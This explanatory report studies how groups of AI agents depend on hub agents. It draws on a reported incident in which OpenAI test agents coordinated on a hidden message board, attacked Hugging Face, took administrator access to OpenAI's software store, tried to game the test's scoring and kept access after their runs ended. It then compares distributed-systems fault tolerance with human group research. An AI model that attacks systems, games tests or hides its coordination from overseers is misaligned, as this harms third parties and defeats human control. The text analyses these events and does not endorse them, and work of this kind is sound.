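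PHASEONE[big] reached more agents than its share of assignments suggests, because the agents it instructed often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. With so small a sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but even 17% would mean around 200 agents. Counting only an agent's own messages understates its reach when others delegate further, which is one reason to follow the arrows of a dependency graph more than one step.

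However, the agents that received assignments did not necessarily need them. Many agents were already working on the same projects before PHASEONE[big] began to direct them, and two of its interventions turned out quite differently.

The first concerned a project to find out how the scoring worked. The project had stalled after the morning of 9 July. PHASEONE[big] put two agents in charge of it, and later a third, and told them to recruit volunteers. Many attempts failed on 10 July, but early on 11 July one volunteer, with help from several peers, obtained a small piece of the information the group wanted. Without the coordinator, the project might well not have resumed.

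The second concerned the agents' machines, which sometimes restarted without warning. PHASEONE[big] assigned one agent to find out when this happened, but it made little progress. After two large waves of restarts surprised everyone, several agents began building automatic logs, apparently without waiting for instructions. One of them, NEWSIG, produced a working system.

The best evidence of real deference comes from agents that volunteered for the coordinators' experiments, which could ruin a volunteer's own chance of passing the test. Because of this risk, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One such agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, and a peer pressed it to keep its promise. It seems to have gone ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled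 their own chances, so they may have thought they were giving up very little. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, which may have made its agents readier to defer.

### A mistake that nobody at the centre corrected

The founder also passed on a false belief. Agents had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained an answer, as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but thought they could not use them. PHASEONE[big] accepted the false belief and organised its largest projects around getting past the supposed check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

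Replacing PHASEONE[big] with another agent would probably not have helped, because this was a common-cause failure of judgement. The belief was on the board before PHASEONE[big] arrived, and any copy that read the same paper was likely to draw the same conclusion.

The group could correct other mistakes. One agent announced that the restarts followed a regular pattern and told a team to prepare for the next wave. When the wave did not come, other agents quickly rejected the theory. This mistake was easier to correct because everyone could see whether a restart had happened, whereas an agent learned nothing about its grade before its run ended. A group can follow a mistaken central agent for a long time if its members cannot observe anything that contradicts it.

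### Leaders that changed with the work

PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, which began on the morning of 11 July. It assigned other agents some work connected with the attack, looking for a link to the test's own machines, but they found none. It then seemed to stop pursuing this, and its record ends shortly afterwards for an unknown reason. By then other agents were handing out most of the work.

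| Agent | When prominent | Apparent route to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | 8–9 July | Started the board |
| PHASEONE[big] | 9–11 July | Large budget and the founder's notes |
| MARB051 | 10–11 July | Gave the attack a place on the board where agents could organise it |
| JAN183411 | 11 July | Made the technical breakthrough on which the rest of the attack relied |
| LILY | 11 July | Assigned agents to parts of the attack |
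| CDA23 | 13 July | Coordinated the remaining work and promoted signed messages |

JAN183411 fits the description "based on merit" much better than PHASEONE[big] does, since it had just achieved something that hundreds of agents wanted. OpenAI reports that it asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, and that they respected the request. One agent reasoned that it needed to wait for JAN183411's permission. For a few hours JAN183411 could hold up much of the group, but others soon reproduced its methods.

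The order of events resembles the alternating dominance in Chen and colleagues' box-pushing experiment, where different agents led as the work changed. It also makes PHASEONE[big] look fairly replaceable, because the board became busier while the agent's share of assignments fell from 20% to 5%. But PHASEONE[big] faded over two days without being removed, which gave others time to take up the role. Losing it suddenly on 9 July, when it was handing out a fifth of the work and had just received the founder's notes, could have done more harm, although the founder might have been able to share the notes again.

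Direct orders also played a limited part in recruiting agents for the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI tag the apparent motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scoring system and only 25 with an assignment or a division of labour. Nobody checked these tags in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they had read about a promising lead, and would probably have joined no matter who was coordinating.

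The mix of messages also suggests that the agents used the board more to share information and get help than to direct one another. Among the messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise, excluding files, about 53% shared information or ideas and 27% were questions or requests. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claims, plans, holds and assignments, though this somewhat undercounts direction because an agent can phrase an order as a request.

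### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents developed a small set of rules for sharing work. An owner was responsible for a project or had the right to change a shared file. Agents used a hold to ask others to pause, a veto to block a proposal, and a stop to tell an agent to end what it was doing. These rules created many ranks with narrow authority. An agent could own one file and have no say over anything else, so losing that agent would affect only the few others that needed the file.

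Some customs came from agents with no special standing. By 9 July the list of messages had become so long that it was slow to read, and one agent created a personal mailbox where others could write to it, but none did. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and asked its peers to use its mailbox. Others copied the practice, so it no longer depended on the agent that started it, and by the end of 13 July the board held over 19,000 mailbox messages.

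Members also noticed when a peer went missing, at least when they were waiting for it. On 9 July an agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its machine and promised to report back, but it fell silent. Over the next ten minutes the others grew more worried, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. In El Kandoussi's group chats, by contrast, agents mostly ignored a member that never worked. The promise to report probably explains the difference, because it gave the other agents a reason to take silence as a sign of trouble.

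The clearest case of informal failover involved a team whose members Wijk and colleagues identify by letters. B owned a file that the whole team needed, and the team's rule was that only B could write to it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. D had its own copy and tested that it worked, but hesitated to upload it. It weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, and looked for a precedent. In an earlier case, C had waited and then restored an approved file. D decided to do the same and announced a countdown so that anyone could object. No one did, and D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would now watch the file instead of writing to it.

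Several things made this succession possible. D had a spare copy, so B had nothing that the team could not get elsewhere. D also had technical permission to write to the shared space, and only the team's rule stopped it from doing so. The countdown gave B and the rest of the team a chance to object. It worked like a lease in a computer system, which expires if its holder does not renew it. B also accepted the change. If it had resumed writing, the two agents would have overwritten each other's work, each acting as the owner.

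This succession is one case, chosen from a huge record partly because it was so orderly. It shows that such agents can manage a succession, but not how often they do. Vetoes also sometimes worked. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to some data and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

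### When the rules failed

A countdown like D's could also be an empty formality. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, and it took the silence as consent. This countdown differed from D's mainly in that the others had little realistic chance to answer. Agents that check a board between long steps of work may need several minutes or longer to notice a message.

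Holds failed because nobody could enforce them. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and had probably overloaded a shared queue, but decided to respect the hold anyway. Another found that somebody had changed its team's files after it had told everyone to hold, so its next job would have run the wrong thing. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent kept flooding a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. JAN183411's hold succeeded, perhaps because the other agents expected to benefit from its next step. If so, they obeyed more because of what it could offer them than because of the rule.

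Agents could also trust a message too much because it had the right form. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted that an action was allowed. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to approve the action, but it could sound as if it did by following the group's customs.

The rules also depended on knowing who was speaking, but anybody could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted under the wrong one and set off an action nobody wanted. Shortly afterwards, CDA23 announced that future go-ahead messages would need a cryptographic signature. An agent signs a message by using a secret key to produce a code, which anyone can check with the matching public key. The first public key appeared at 07:33, and by 09:51 at least 19 agents had posted one. By the end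 of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

That was a fast repair for a group with no administrator, and it made impersonation harder. But a signature shows only that a message came from whoever first claimed the name with that key, not that the sender deserves to be followed. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so a forged message might have worked too. Signing could also make succession harder, because if a coordinator stops without sharing its secret key, its replacement cannot speak in its name and has to earn the others' trust from scratch.

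### The simultaneous stop of 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. An AI analysis identified eleven agents, including JAN183411, as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. Work on the attack then fell sharply.

Nobody has explained why the runs stopped. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably ended them, because no agent had mentioned that many budgets were about to run out at once. Much of the loss came from two batches of agents that had started at different times. The investigators did not check the ends of the records to confirm that the runs broke off suddenly.

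The group lost all eleven of its coordinators, and their failures were probably not independent. If half the agents had stopped at random, the chance of losing all eleven would have been about 1 in 2,000. Even if 80% had stopped, it would have been only 9%. The coordinators may have been concentrated in the affected batches, which would make their loss another common-cause failure.

The fall in activity has at least three possible causes, which predict different things.

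- Lost coordinators: the remaining agents did not know what to do next. Each of them should then have achieved less than before, with more duplicated work and more conflicts.
- Lost members: fewer agents sent fewer messages. Total activity should then have fallen roughly in line with the number of agents, while each remaining agent worked much as before.
- Poor results: the attack had not revealed how the scoring worked, so agents gave up on it. Interest should then have declined among agents that kept running, and their effort should have moved elsewhere.

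Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity to both the ended runs and the lack of useful results. Hugging Face also shut the agents out, but only on 13 July, when activity had already dropped, so this cannot explain how the fall began.

The remaining agents appear to have kept their ability to organise after their leaders stopped. OpenAI's technical report lists further successful intrusions on the evening of 12 July and on 13 July. Much of the effort on 13 July went into OpenAI's own software store, where agents gained administrator access. CDA23 was coordinating that work, so a new coordinator had emerged within about 30 hours of the old ones stopping. The signing scheme also dates from the morning of 13 July, which suggests the group could still agree on new security practices.

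Poor results could also explain the move to a different target, since PHASEONE[big] had lost interest in the attack for the same reason. The loss of members must also have reduced the number of messages, because agents that have stopped send none. It probably accounts for much of the fall, although the published figures do not settle how much. Two useful checks would be to compare the number of messages per remaining agent before and after 01:30 and to count how often agents repeated each other's work. The coordinators' absence may still have mattered. The mix-up over names came a day after they stopped, but it could have happened at any time because agents had been free to use any name from the start.

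The timing of events is also uncertain. The investigators had approximate start and end times for each record, but had to reconstruct the times of most individual actions from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Some records also end before the agent stopped working. Of the 100 messages the investigators traced, three came from agents whose records had ended between half an hour and three and a half hours earlier. A few of the agents that seem to have stopped at 01:30 may therefore have continued for a while.

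The stop was a poor substitute for a test that removed only the coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped too. The surviving agents found new work and a new coordinator within about a day, but the stop doesn't show how much more they would have done with the old coordinators. Unlike the founder, the agents that stopped on 12 July seem to have had no warning and so no chance to hand over their work, though much of what they knew was already on the board.

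### The board outlasts its users

After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages as the first wave had. The custom of signing had passed to newcomers after most of the agents that developed it were gone. Wijk and colleagues did not study this later wave, because it fell outside the dates OpenAI had set, so they do not say whether it had its own coordinators.

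Working files also survived. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found files that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to be present, so a shared channel can reduce key-person risk by keeping a hub agent's posts available after it stops. This is a drawback for the people responsible for the agents, because ending the runs does not undo what the agents have learned.

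The group had also lost a whole board before. Agents had been leaving messages for each other in the software store since May, first as notes in files. On 4 July their heavy use brought down the store, the one thing that all the group's members shared. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But OpenAI later said that engineers had rebuilt the store to fix a security problem, that this happened to clear the board, and that the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the board was for.

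The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again, now in the names of folders instead of inside files. No old messages had survived for them to learn from. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded improvised collaboration. The founder of the main board nevertheless seems to have worked out the idea for itself when it noticed that other agents could see the folders it created. As with the mailboxes, another copy would probably have had the same idea, so the group did not need any particular agent to restore its channel.

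The agents also had alternatives to the main board. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's account, mentions several communication platforms in this one incident. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the messages that passed through the software store went through the main board, so its loss would have stopped nearly all of that traffic for a time. As a hub, the board was extremely central but fairly easy to replace. Its contents would have been harder to replace, since a new board would have started empty unless agents had kept copies.

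OpenAI finally closed the board on 20 July by disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It stopped the tests at about the same time, so the agents had no chance to build another.

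## What fault tolerance in computer systems shows

Engineers can build a group of computers that replaces a crashed leader within seconds without losing any of the group's decisions. To make this possible, they set rules in advance for who belongs to the group, how many members must agree, and when a leader's authority ends. Informal hierarchies of AI agents rarely have such rules. Well-designed computer systems also fail in ways that electing a new leader cannot fix, for example when a leader keeps running but gives wrong answers, or when one fault hits every spare copy.

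### How five machines replace a leader

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a procedure for keeping the same record on several machines. In a group of five, one machine is the leader, which receives every request and sends a copy to the other four. A request takes effect only once three of the five machines, counting the leader, have stored it.

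The leader also sends heartbeats, short regular messages that show it is still running. After each heartbeat, every other machine starts a timer of random length, typically a fraction of a second. If the leader crashes, the machine whose timer runs out first asks the others for their votes. Each machine votes only once per election and refuses any candidate whose record is behind its own. A candidate with three votes becomes the leader. Because the timers are random, two candidates are unlikely to split the vote. If they do, the machines hold another election.

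The number three matters because any two groups of three machines out of five share at least one member. Two candidates cannot both win, since they would need six votes. The three machines that elect a new leader must also include one that stored the latest decision, and that machine will not vote for a candidate that lacks the decision. The group can therefore survive any two crashes.

A five-machine system stops after a third crash, even though two machines still work. Rutgers University's *Raft distributed consensus* gives an example of why. If the last two machines carried on alone and then failed, and two of the others restarted, the restarted machines would have no record of what had happened in between. If a broken network splits the five machines into groups of three and two, the group of two also stops working. If a group of AI agents split into two halves that lost contact, they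 would have no such rule unless someone supplied it, so each half might follow a different hub and do conflicting work.

Raft loses little in a crash because the other machines continuously copy the leader's log. An informal hub may share its notes only when a peer asks for them, so if it stops suddenly, any notes it hasn't shared are lost.

### Leases and late messages

A leader can lose contact with the others without noticing, and go on acting as leader after they have replaced it. Many systems guard against this with a lease, which gives the leader authority that expires after a set time unless the others renew it. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google used leases in Chubby, a service that other programs use to agree on which of them is in charge. Chubby usually runs on five machines. They elect a master, give it a lease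 of a few seconds during which they will not elect another, and keep renewing the lease while the master works. If the master disappears, the others wait for the lease to expire and then vote. Two elections took 4 and 6 seconds, and some took as long as 30.

Even with a lease, an old leader's last command may arrive after the new leader has started work. Chubby therefore numbers each new holder of a lock. Programs attach this number to their commands, and the receiving machine can reject a command if its number is out of date. The OpenAI agents had no such safeguard when one of them took over a silent owner's file.

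### Members that lie

Raft assumes that a machine either follows the rules or stops. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending "yes" to one peer and "no" to another. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A group needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes, but 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine members.

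To see why the extra members are needed, suppose a group has n members, up to f of them faulty. The faulty members may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after n − f answers. But the members that haven't answered may be honest and merely slow, in which case up to f of the answers received may be false. That could leave only n − 2f honest answers, which outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f. With seven members, two of them faulty, the group decides after five answers, at least three of them honest. With six members, it would decide after four, and two false answers could tie with two honest ones.

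A large enough group can still fail if its members communicate through too few others. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives a second condition: the number of liars, f, must be less than half the smallest number of members whose loss would split the network. Losing the centre splits a star, so a star cannot tolerate even one liar, however many members it has. The centre could give each outer agent a different account of what the others had said. Tolerating one liar requires a network that stays connected after losing any two members. A group organised around one hub might therefore recover well when the hub crashes, if the agents know how to reach one another, and still have no defence when the hub lies.

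The 3f + 1 rule also assumes that each member votes only once. On the OpenAI agents' message board, where agents could invent names, one lying agent could have voted any number of times under different names.

### How Google's teams came to depend on Chubby

Google built Chubby mainly so that groups of servers could choose a leader and store small amounts of information about themselves. Its designers did not foresee its most popular use, which was looking up the network addresses of other programs. Burrows also describes a module that one team wrote to track data uploads by a small set of people. Two other services reused it for many more users, until those services took up more space in Chubby than all its other users combined. Moving their data elsewhere took about a year.

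Burrows found that Google's developers seldom thought about failure and tended to treat Chubby as though it were always available. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that started a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new master. By Burrows's estimate, this magnified a single failure a hundredfold in time and in the number of machines affected. Many other developers had their programs shut down when notified of a new master, although Google had intended the notice only as a prompt to check for changes. In both cases Chubby had replaced its master successfully, and the damage came from how its users reacted.

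By 2006, Google was reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and giving them software that shielded their programs from its outages. This was apparently not enough, especially for the global version of Chubby, whose machines were so far apart that they rarely failed together. Teams therefore built services that depended on it, assuming it would never go down, and when it did, those services failed too. From 2009, Google's engineers switched Chubby off on purpose to prevent this. If real failures in a quarter have not used up the downtime that Chubby's target allows, the engineers create an outage. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

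A planned outage is a targeted removal test that engineers repeat on a schedule. Its main advantage is that it reveals a new dependency within months, before other teams have built on it. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, most of the company's deliberate failures go roughly as planned, but some expose weaknesses or hidden dependencies.

People who run groups of AI agents could do something similar by pausing the busiest agent for a few minutes and recording which others stop, which find another source and which continue without a check they should have waited for. This would suit informal hierarchies well, since nobody has a list of who depends on whom. However, because a paused agent comes back with its memory intact, the test would not show what the group would lose if that agent were gone permanently.

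### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, so the updates would continue if one failed.

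One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the list, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address in the Northern Virginia region. None of the three copies could repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand. The fault could not have occurred with only one copy running. A check at the moment of writing, like the one Chubby's lock numbers allow, would probably have prevented it.

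The database was back in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than fourteen. A system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and it could not renew these leases without DynamoDB. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it finished. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines. Later, a backlog of network settings caused healthy machines to fail their health checks. Automatic failover took them out of service, which left some customers without enough capacity until engineers turned the failover off.

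The outage also spread through a dependency that customers could hardly have known about. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, looked up some users' permissions through Northern Virginia even when those users were on another continent. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not run queries with one common type of login. Some may have chosen a distant region to avoid such a failure. Groups of AI agents can easily have similar hidden dependencies. For example, two agents may seem to be alternatives to each other when both get their facts from a third.

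### Gray failures

The AWS support site moved to another region during the outage, as planned. Its designers had also prepared for the system holding account details to stop responding. Instead, that system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers. This is an example of a gray failure, in which a component keeps running and responding but does its job badly. A monitor that checks only for a response doesn't detect the problem, even though users experience it.

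*MeshHeal* applies the term to AI agents and compares the effects of degrading a worker and degrading a manager. In the AutoGen framework, every task passed through one manager agent. The group solved 66% of a set of maths problems when only a worker was degraded, 14% when only the manager was degraded, and 77% after both had recovered. The researchers degraded agents by switching them to a very small model, so this is a severe case. A subtler decline would do less harm per task but might go unnoticed for longer.

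To detect gray failures, MeshHeal has agents review each other's work and compares each agent's scores with those of peers doing the same kind of task. This comparison was more reliable than a fixed pass mark, which in one test wrongly excluded all four healthy agents. On average, the group excluded a degraded agent after 8 to 12 tasks and readmitted it about 45 tasks after it recovered. In an informal hierarchy, however, an agent that is the only one doing its job has no peers to compare with, so the hubs a group most depends on are the hardest to check this way.

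### How much protection spare copies give

If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of tasks. If instead a fifth of each agent's failures have a cause that always affects both, both fail on 2% of tasks from that cause alone. To keep its overall rate at 10%, each agent must also fail on 8.2% of the remaining tasks. If those failures are independent, they coincide on about 0.7% of all tasks. The joint failure rate is therefore about 2.7%, nearly three times the rate when all failures are independent.

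| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

With shared causes, adding copies never brings the rate below 2%, and the first spare provides almost all of the benefit. Making the two copies less alike would help more than adding a third. If only a tenth of their failures were shared, two copies would fail together on 1.8% of tasks, less often than three of the more similar copies.

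Chubby's record fits this pattern. Google put Chubby's machines in separate places, for example in different racks, to make simultaneous hardware faults less likely. Chubby still lost data six times in a few dozen years of combined operation, four times because of software errors and twice because of operator mistakes. The copies ran the same software, so a bug could affect them all.

The shared fraction could be much higher than a fifth for AI agents, because copies of a model often make the same choices in Anthropic's experiments. Nobody has measured this fraction for hubs and their replacements.

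Voting gives less protection than the table suggests, because the group needs most of its members to be right, not just one. Three independent agents that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority on up to 2.8% of tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on voting and treats a model's errors like crashes, so 2f + 1 agents are enough to outvote f wrong ones. This is reasonable if a dependable program counts the votes and the errors are mostly independent. If the agents share a misconception, more than f of them can easily be wrong at once.

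### Which methods carry over to AI agents

Methods for handling server crashes carry over well to AI agents. An agent whose run has ended is as silent as a crashed server, and the others can detect its loss with heartbeats and limit its authority with a lease. Choosing how long to wait before replacing a silent agent is harder. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed three models on the same questions. On competition maths problems, the fastest took about 6 seconds per round and the slowest about 370. A group that gave up on silent agents after a minute would have replaced some that were still working. A small program could send heartbeats while the model thinks, but it would keep sending them if the model were stuck.

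Voting is harder to carry over to AI agents, because members can't tell what counts as a majority unless they know how many members there are. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that groups of agents need to let members come and go. Chubby can also replace its machines, but it records each change in a list that they all share. Nobody could have known how many votes made a majority among the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, because many of them stopped without notice.

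Systems like Raft also assume that machines that carry out the same commands in the same order end up in the same state. AI agents break this assumption. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their outputs vary even when the input is the same, and that the meaning of messages can change as agents pass them on. A replacement may therefore make different decisions from the old hub, even after reading all of its notes.

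It is also often unclear whether an agent's output is faulty. Raft machines vote on what the record contains, and a decision is final once most of them have stored it. Agents that vote on an answer, however, may change their minds after reading one another's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, changed its answer to 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after such an exchange, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer. Unstable majorities may thus become less common as models improve, but the weaker model would have missed many correct answers if voting had stopped at the first majority. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* points out that a majority can also approve a leader's poor proposal when other members have better ones.

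In one respect, AI agents are easier to replace than servers. A server needs the right software to take over a job, but a general-purpose model can often do work outside its assigned role. MeshHeal gave agents specialities through their instructions and found that Llama 3.1-70B scored 78% both inside and outside its speciality. Roles that exist only in an agent's instructions should therefore be easy to fill.

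### Tests of elections and agreement

Capable models can elect a leader when nothing goes wrong. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4 to 16 copies of a model in networks where each could write only to its neighbours. After several rounds, every agent had to state whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 96% of the time, and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 19% of the time. It was harder for a group to choose several coordinators so that every link had one on at least one end and none was unnecessary. The best model managed this 73% of the time. Current models would probably do better on both tasks. But the test ended with the election, so it did not examine whether a group can notice that its leader has gone and elect another.

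A Raft machine compares its records with a candidate's before voting, but agents may also vote for reasons unrelated to the job. In a transcript from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent labelled as a GPT model switches its support to another GPT agent so that the GPT agents can present a united front. If the labels match the real models, a leader chosen this way would share many of its supporters' blind spots.

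Small models often fail to agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer any number, yet only 42% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of runs and the smaller in 16%. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid result. A warning that some agents might be malicious, when none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75% to 59%. Suspicion can therefore make agreement less likely, which matters to a group deciding whether to trust a new hub.

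Anand and Pappas ran a similar test with an even smaller model and added saboteurs. The 15 honest agents often failed to agree, although there were few enough saboteurs for agreement to be possible in theory. The researchers then added a simple program that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. With two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in one of ten runs without the program and in all ten with it. But the saboteurs always pushed towards extreme numbers, and the program would not have stopped one that proposed a plausible number. The method is also hard to extend to plans or written advice, which have no highest and lowest values.

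In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams of up to five coding agents with a single agent. Teams whose tasks had been divided in advance typically worked 1.36 times as fast as the single agent, while teams that divided the work themselves worked only 0.88 times as fast. The self-organized teams overwrote each other's files and typically had 19 failed tests, against 4 for the other teams. However, they lost less time waiting for slow members, because others could pick up unfinished work. These results suggest that a group that loses its coordinator may keep going but work less efficiently than one agent alone. The researchers did not test this by removing an agent partway through, and they left fault tolerance to future work.

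Agents do not have to reach every agreement by conversation. Google offered its lock service, Chubby, as a shared service partly because many programs were not written to take part in elections. A program that uses a lock service can also work safely even if it is the only one of its group still running. Designers could give AI agents a similar service to record who holds each role and when that role expires. The service would not check whether the holder was competent, and the agents would come to depend on it. But engineers can specify exactly what a lock service should do, so it is much easier to copy and test than an agent that has become a hub by accident.

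## What happens when human groups lose a key member

The loss of a key member can end a human group, slow it down or improve it. Most open-source software projects that lose all their main developers do not attract a new one. Scientists publish 5% to 8% less after a star co-author dies, while basketball teams have done better after a star's return from injury than before the injury. Unlike a person, a lost AI agent can be replaced with a fresh copy of the same model. But the copy starts without the lost agent's recent experience, credentials or reputation unless someone passes them on.

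### Leaders made by their position

Who becomes a group's leader can depend on little more than who can write to whom. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) tested this on 100 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experiments built on the psychologist Alex Bavelas's work on how central each position in a network is, and became widely known through Leavitt's 1951 paper.

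Groups of five sat around a table with partitions between them and passed written notes through slots. Leavitt created four layouts by blocking some of the slots, and five groups used each layout. In the circle, everyone could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the wheel, which is the star from earlier sections, four members could write only to the fifth. In the Y, the central member could write to three others, one of whom relayed notes to and from the remaining member.

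Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find that symbol and make sure everyone knew it, then repeat the task with new cards for a total of 15 problems. Each problem required at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer.

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
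| Fastest correct solution (average, seconds) | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution (average) | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors per group, all 15 problems (average) | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors per group, last 8 problems (average) | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members who named the most central person as leader (of 25) | No centre | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Enjoyment of own job, from 0 to 100 (average) | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

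Leavitt did not pick the central students for their ability, yet every wheel member who thought the group had a leader named the person at the centre. In the circle, only about half the members named a leader, and their choices were scattered around the table. Some central students did not want the role. In the chain, a few tried to pass all the information to a neighbour and let the neighbour decide, and at least one gradually realised that they had to do the job even if they didn't want to.

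The wheel groups were faster because their members did not have to work out how to organise themselves. They usually had a method by the fourth or fifth problem, while the circle groups never settled on one. In theory the circle is quicker, because its members can all have the answer after three rounds of messages, compared with five in the wheel. The times varied so much that Leavitt did not trust the differences in typical speed, and only the fastest solutions differed reliably.

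Having one person in charge also had drawbacks. Central members of the wheel rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 43. In one wheel group, the central student mistook the others' notes for answers and passed them on, which explains most of the wheel's errors in the early problems. Circle members corrected 61% of their errors, more than members of any other layout. Leavitt suggests that people in outer positions come to see themselves as subordinates and accept whatever answer reaches them.

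The wheel groups were also slower to adopt a good idea. Since there were only six symbols, a student could save time by sending the one symbol missing from their card instead of the five on it. Members of two circle groups discovered this trick, and everyone in both groups adopted it. Members of four wheel groups also discovered it, but only one of those groups adopted it fully, and a wheel member who proposed it was told not to use it. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the pattern of edge members having little influence.

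Leavitt never removed the central student. Removing that student from the wheel would have left the other four unable to communicate, but only because the partitions stopped them from writing to anyone else. The experiments are good evidence that a central position can create a leader, but they don't show how people come to occupy such positions when everyone can talk to everyone.

### Hidden leaders in groups that claim to have none

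In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), Jo Freeman, an activist in the American women's liberation movement, examined the movement's supposedly leaderless groups. The idea of leaderless groups, she writes, began as a healthy reaction against an over-structured society and then became a dogma. She argues that any group that meets for long enough will develop a structure, whatever its members' abilities or intentions. Without formal rules, this structure tends to follow friendships. Friends talk between meetings, listen to one another and settle matters before the others hear of them, so newcomers may not know how the group makes decisions.

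Freeman's main concern is that nobody can hold such leaders to account, because members cannot vote out someone who holds no official position. Freeman therefore recommends making the structure open, for example by giving specific people authority over specific tasks, rotating those tasks and sharing information widely.

The argument also implies that a group which denies having leaders is unlikely to plan for losing one. It may discover only after a member has left that this person was the one who booked the hall, knew the journalists and settled the quarrels.

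Cathy Levine replied in the anarchist journal Black Rose with *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974). Levine defends small leaderless groups as a deliberate strategy and argues that formal rules do not address the real source of domination, confident and aggressive people overruling insecure ones. Members of a small group who trust each other can confront this directly, while a large organisation may just elect the confident people to office.

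Freeman and Levine both argue from experience in political movements, and neither measured how often hidden elites form. Leavitt's circle groups are a partial exception to Freeman's rule, since they developed no stable organisation or agreed leader, and their members were fairly happy. But they worked together for only about 50 minutes and were the least efficient groups in the experiment. Levine's argument depends on groups being small enough for all members to know each other, which would be hard among hundreds of AI agents.

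### Counting the people a software project depends on

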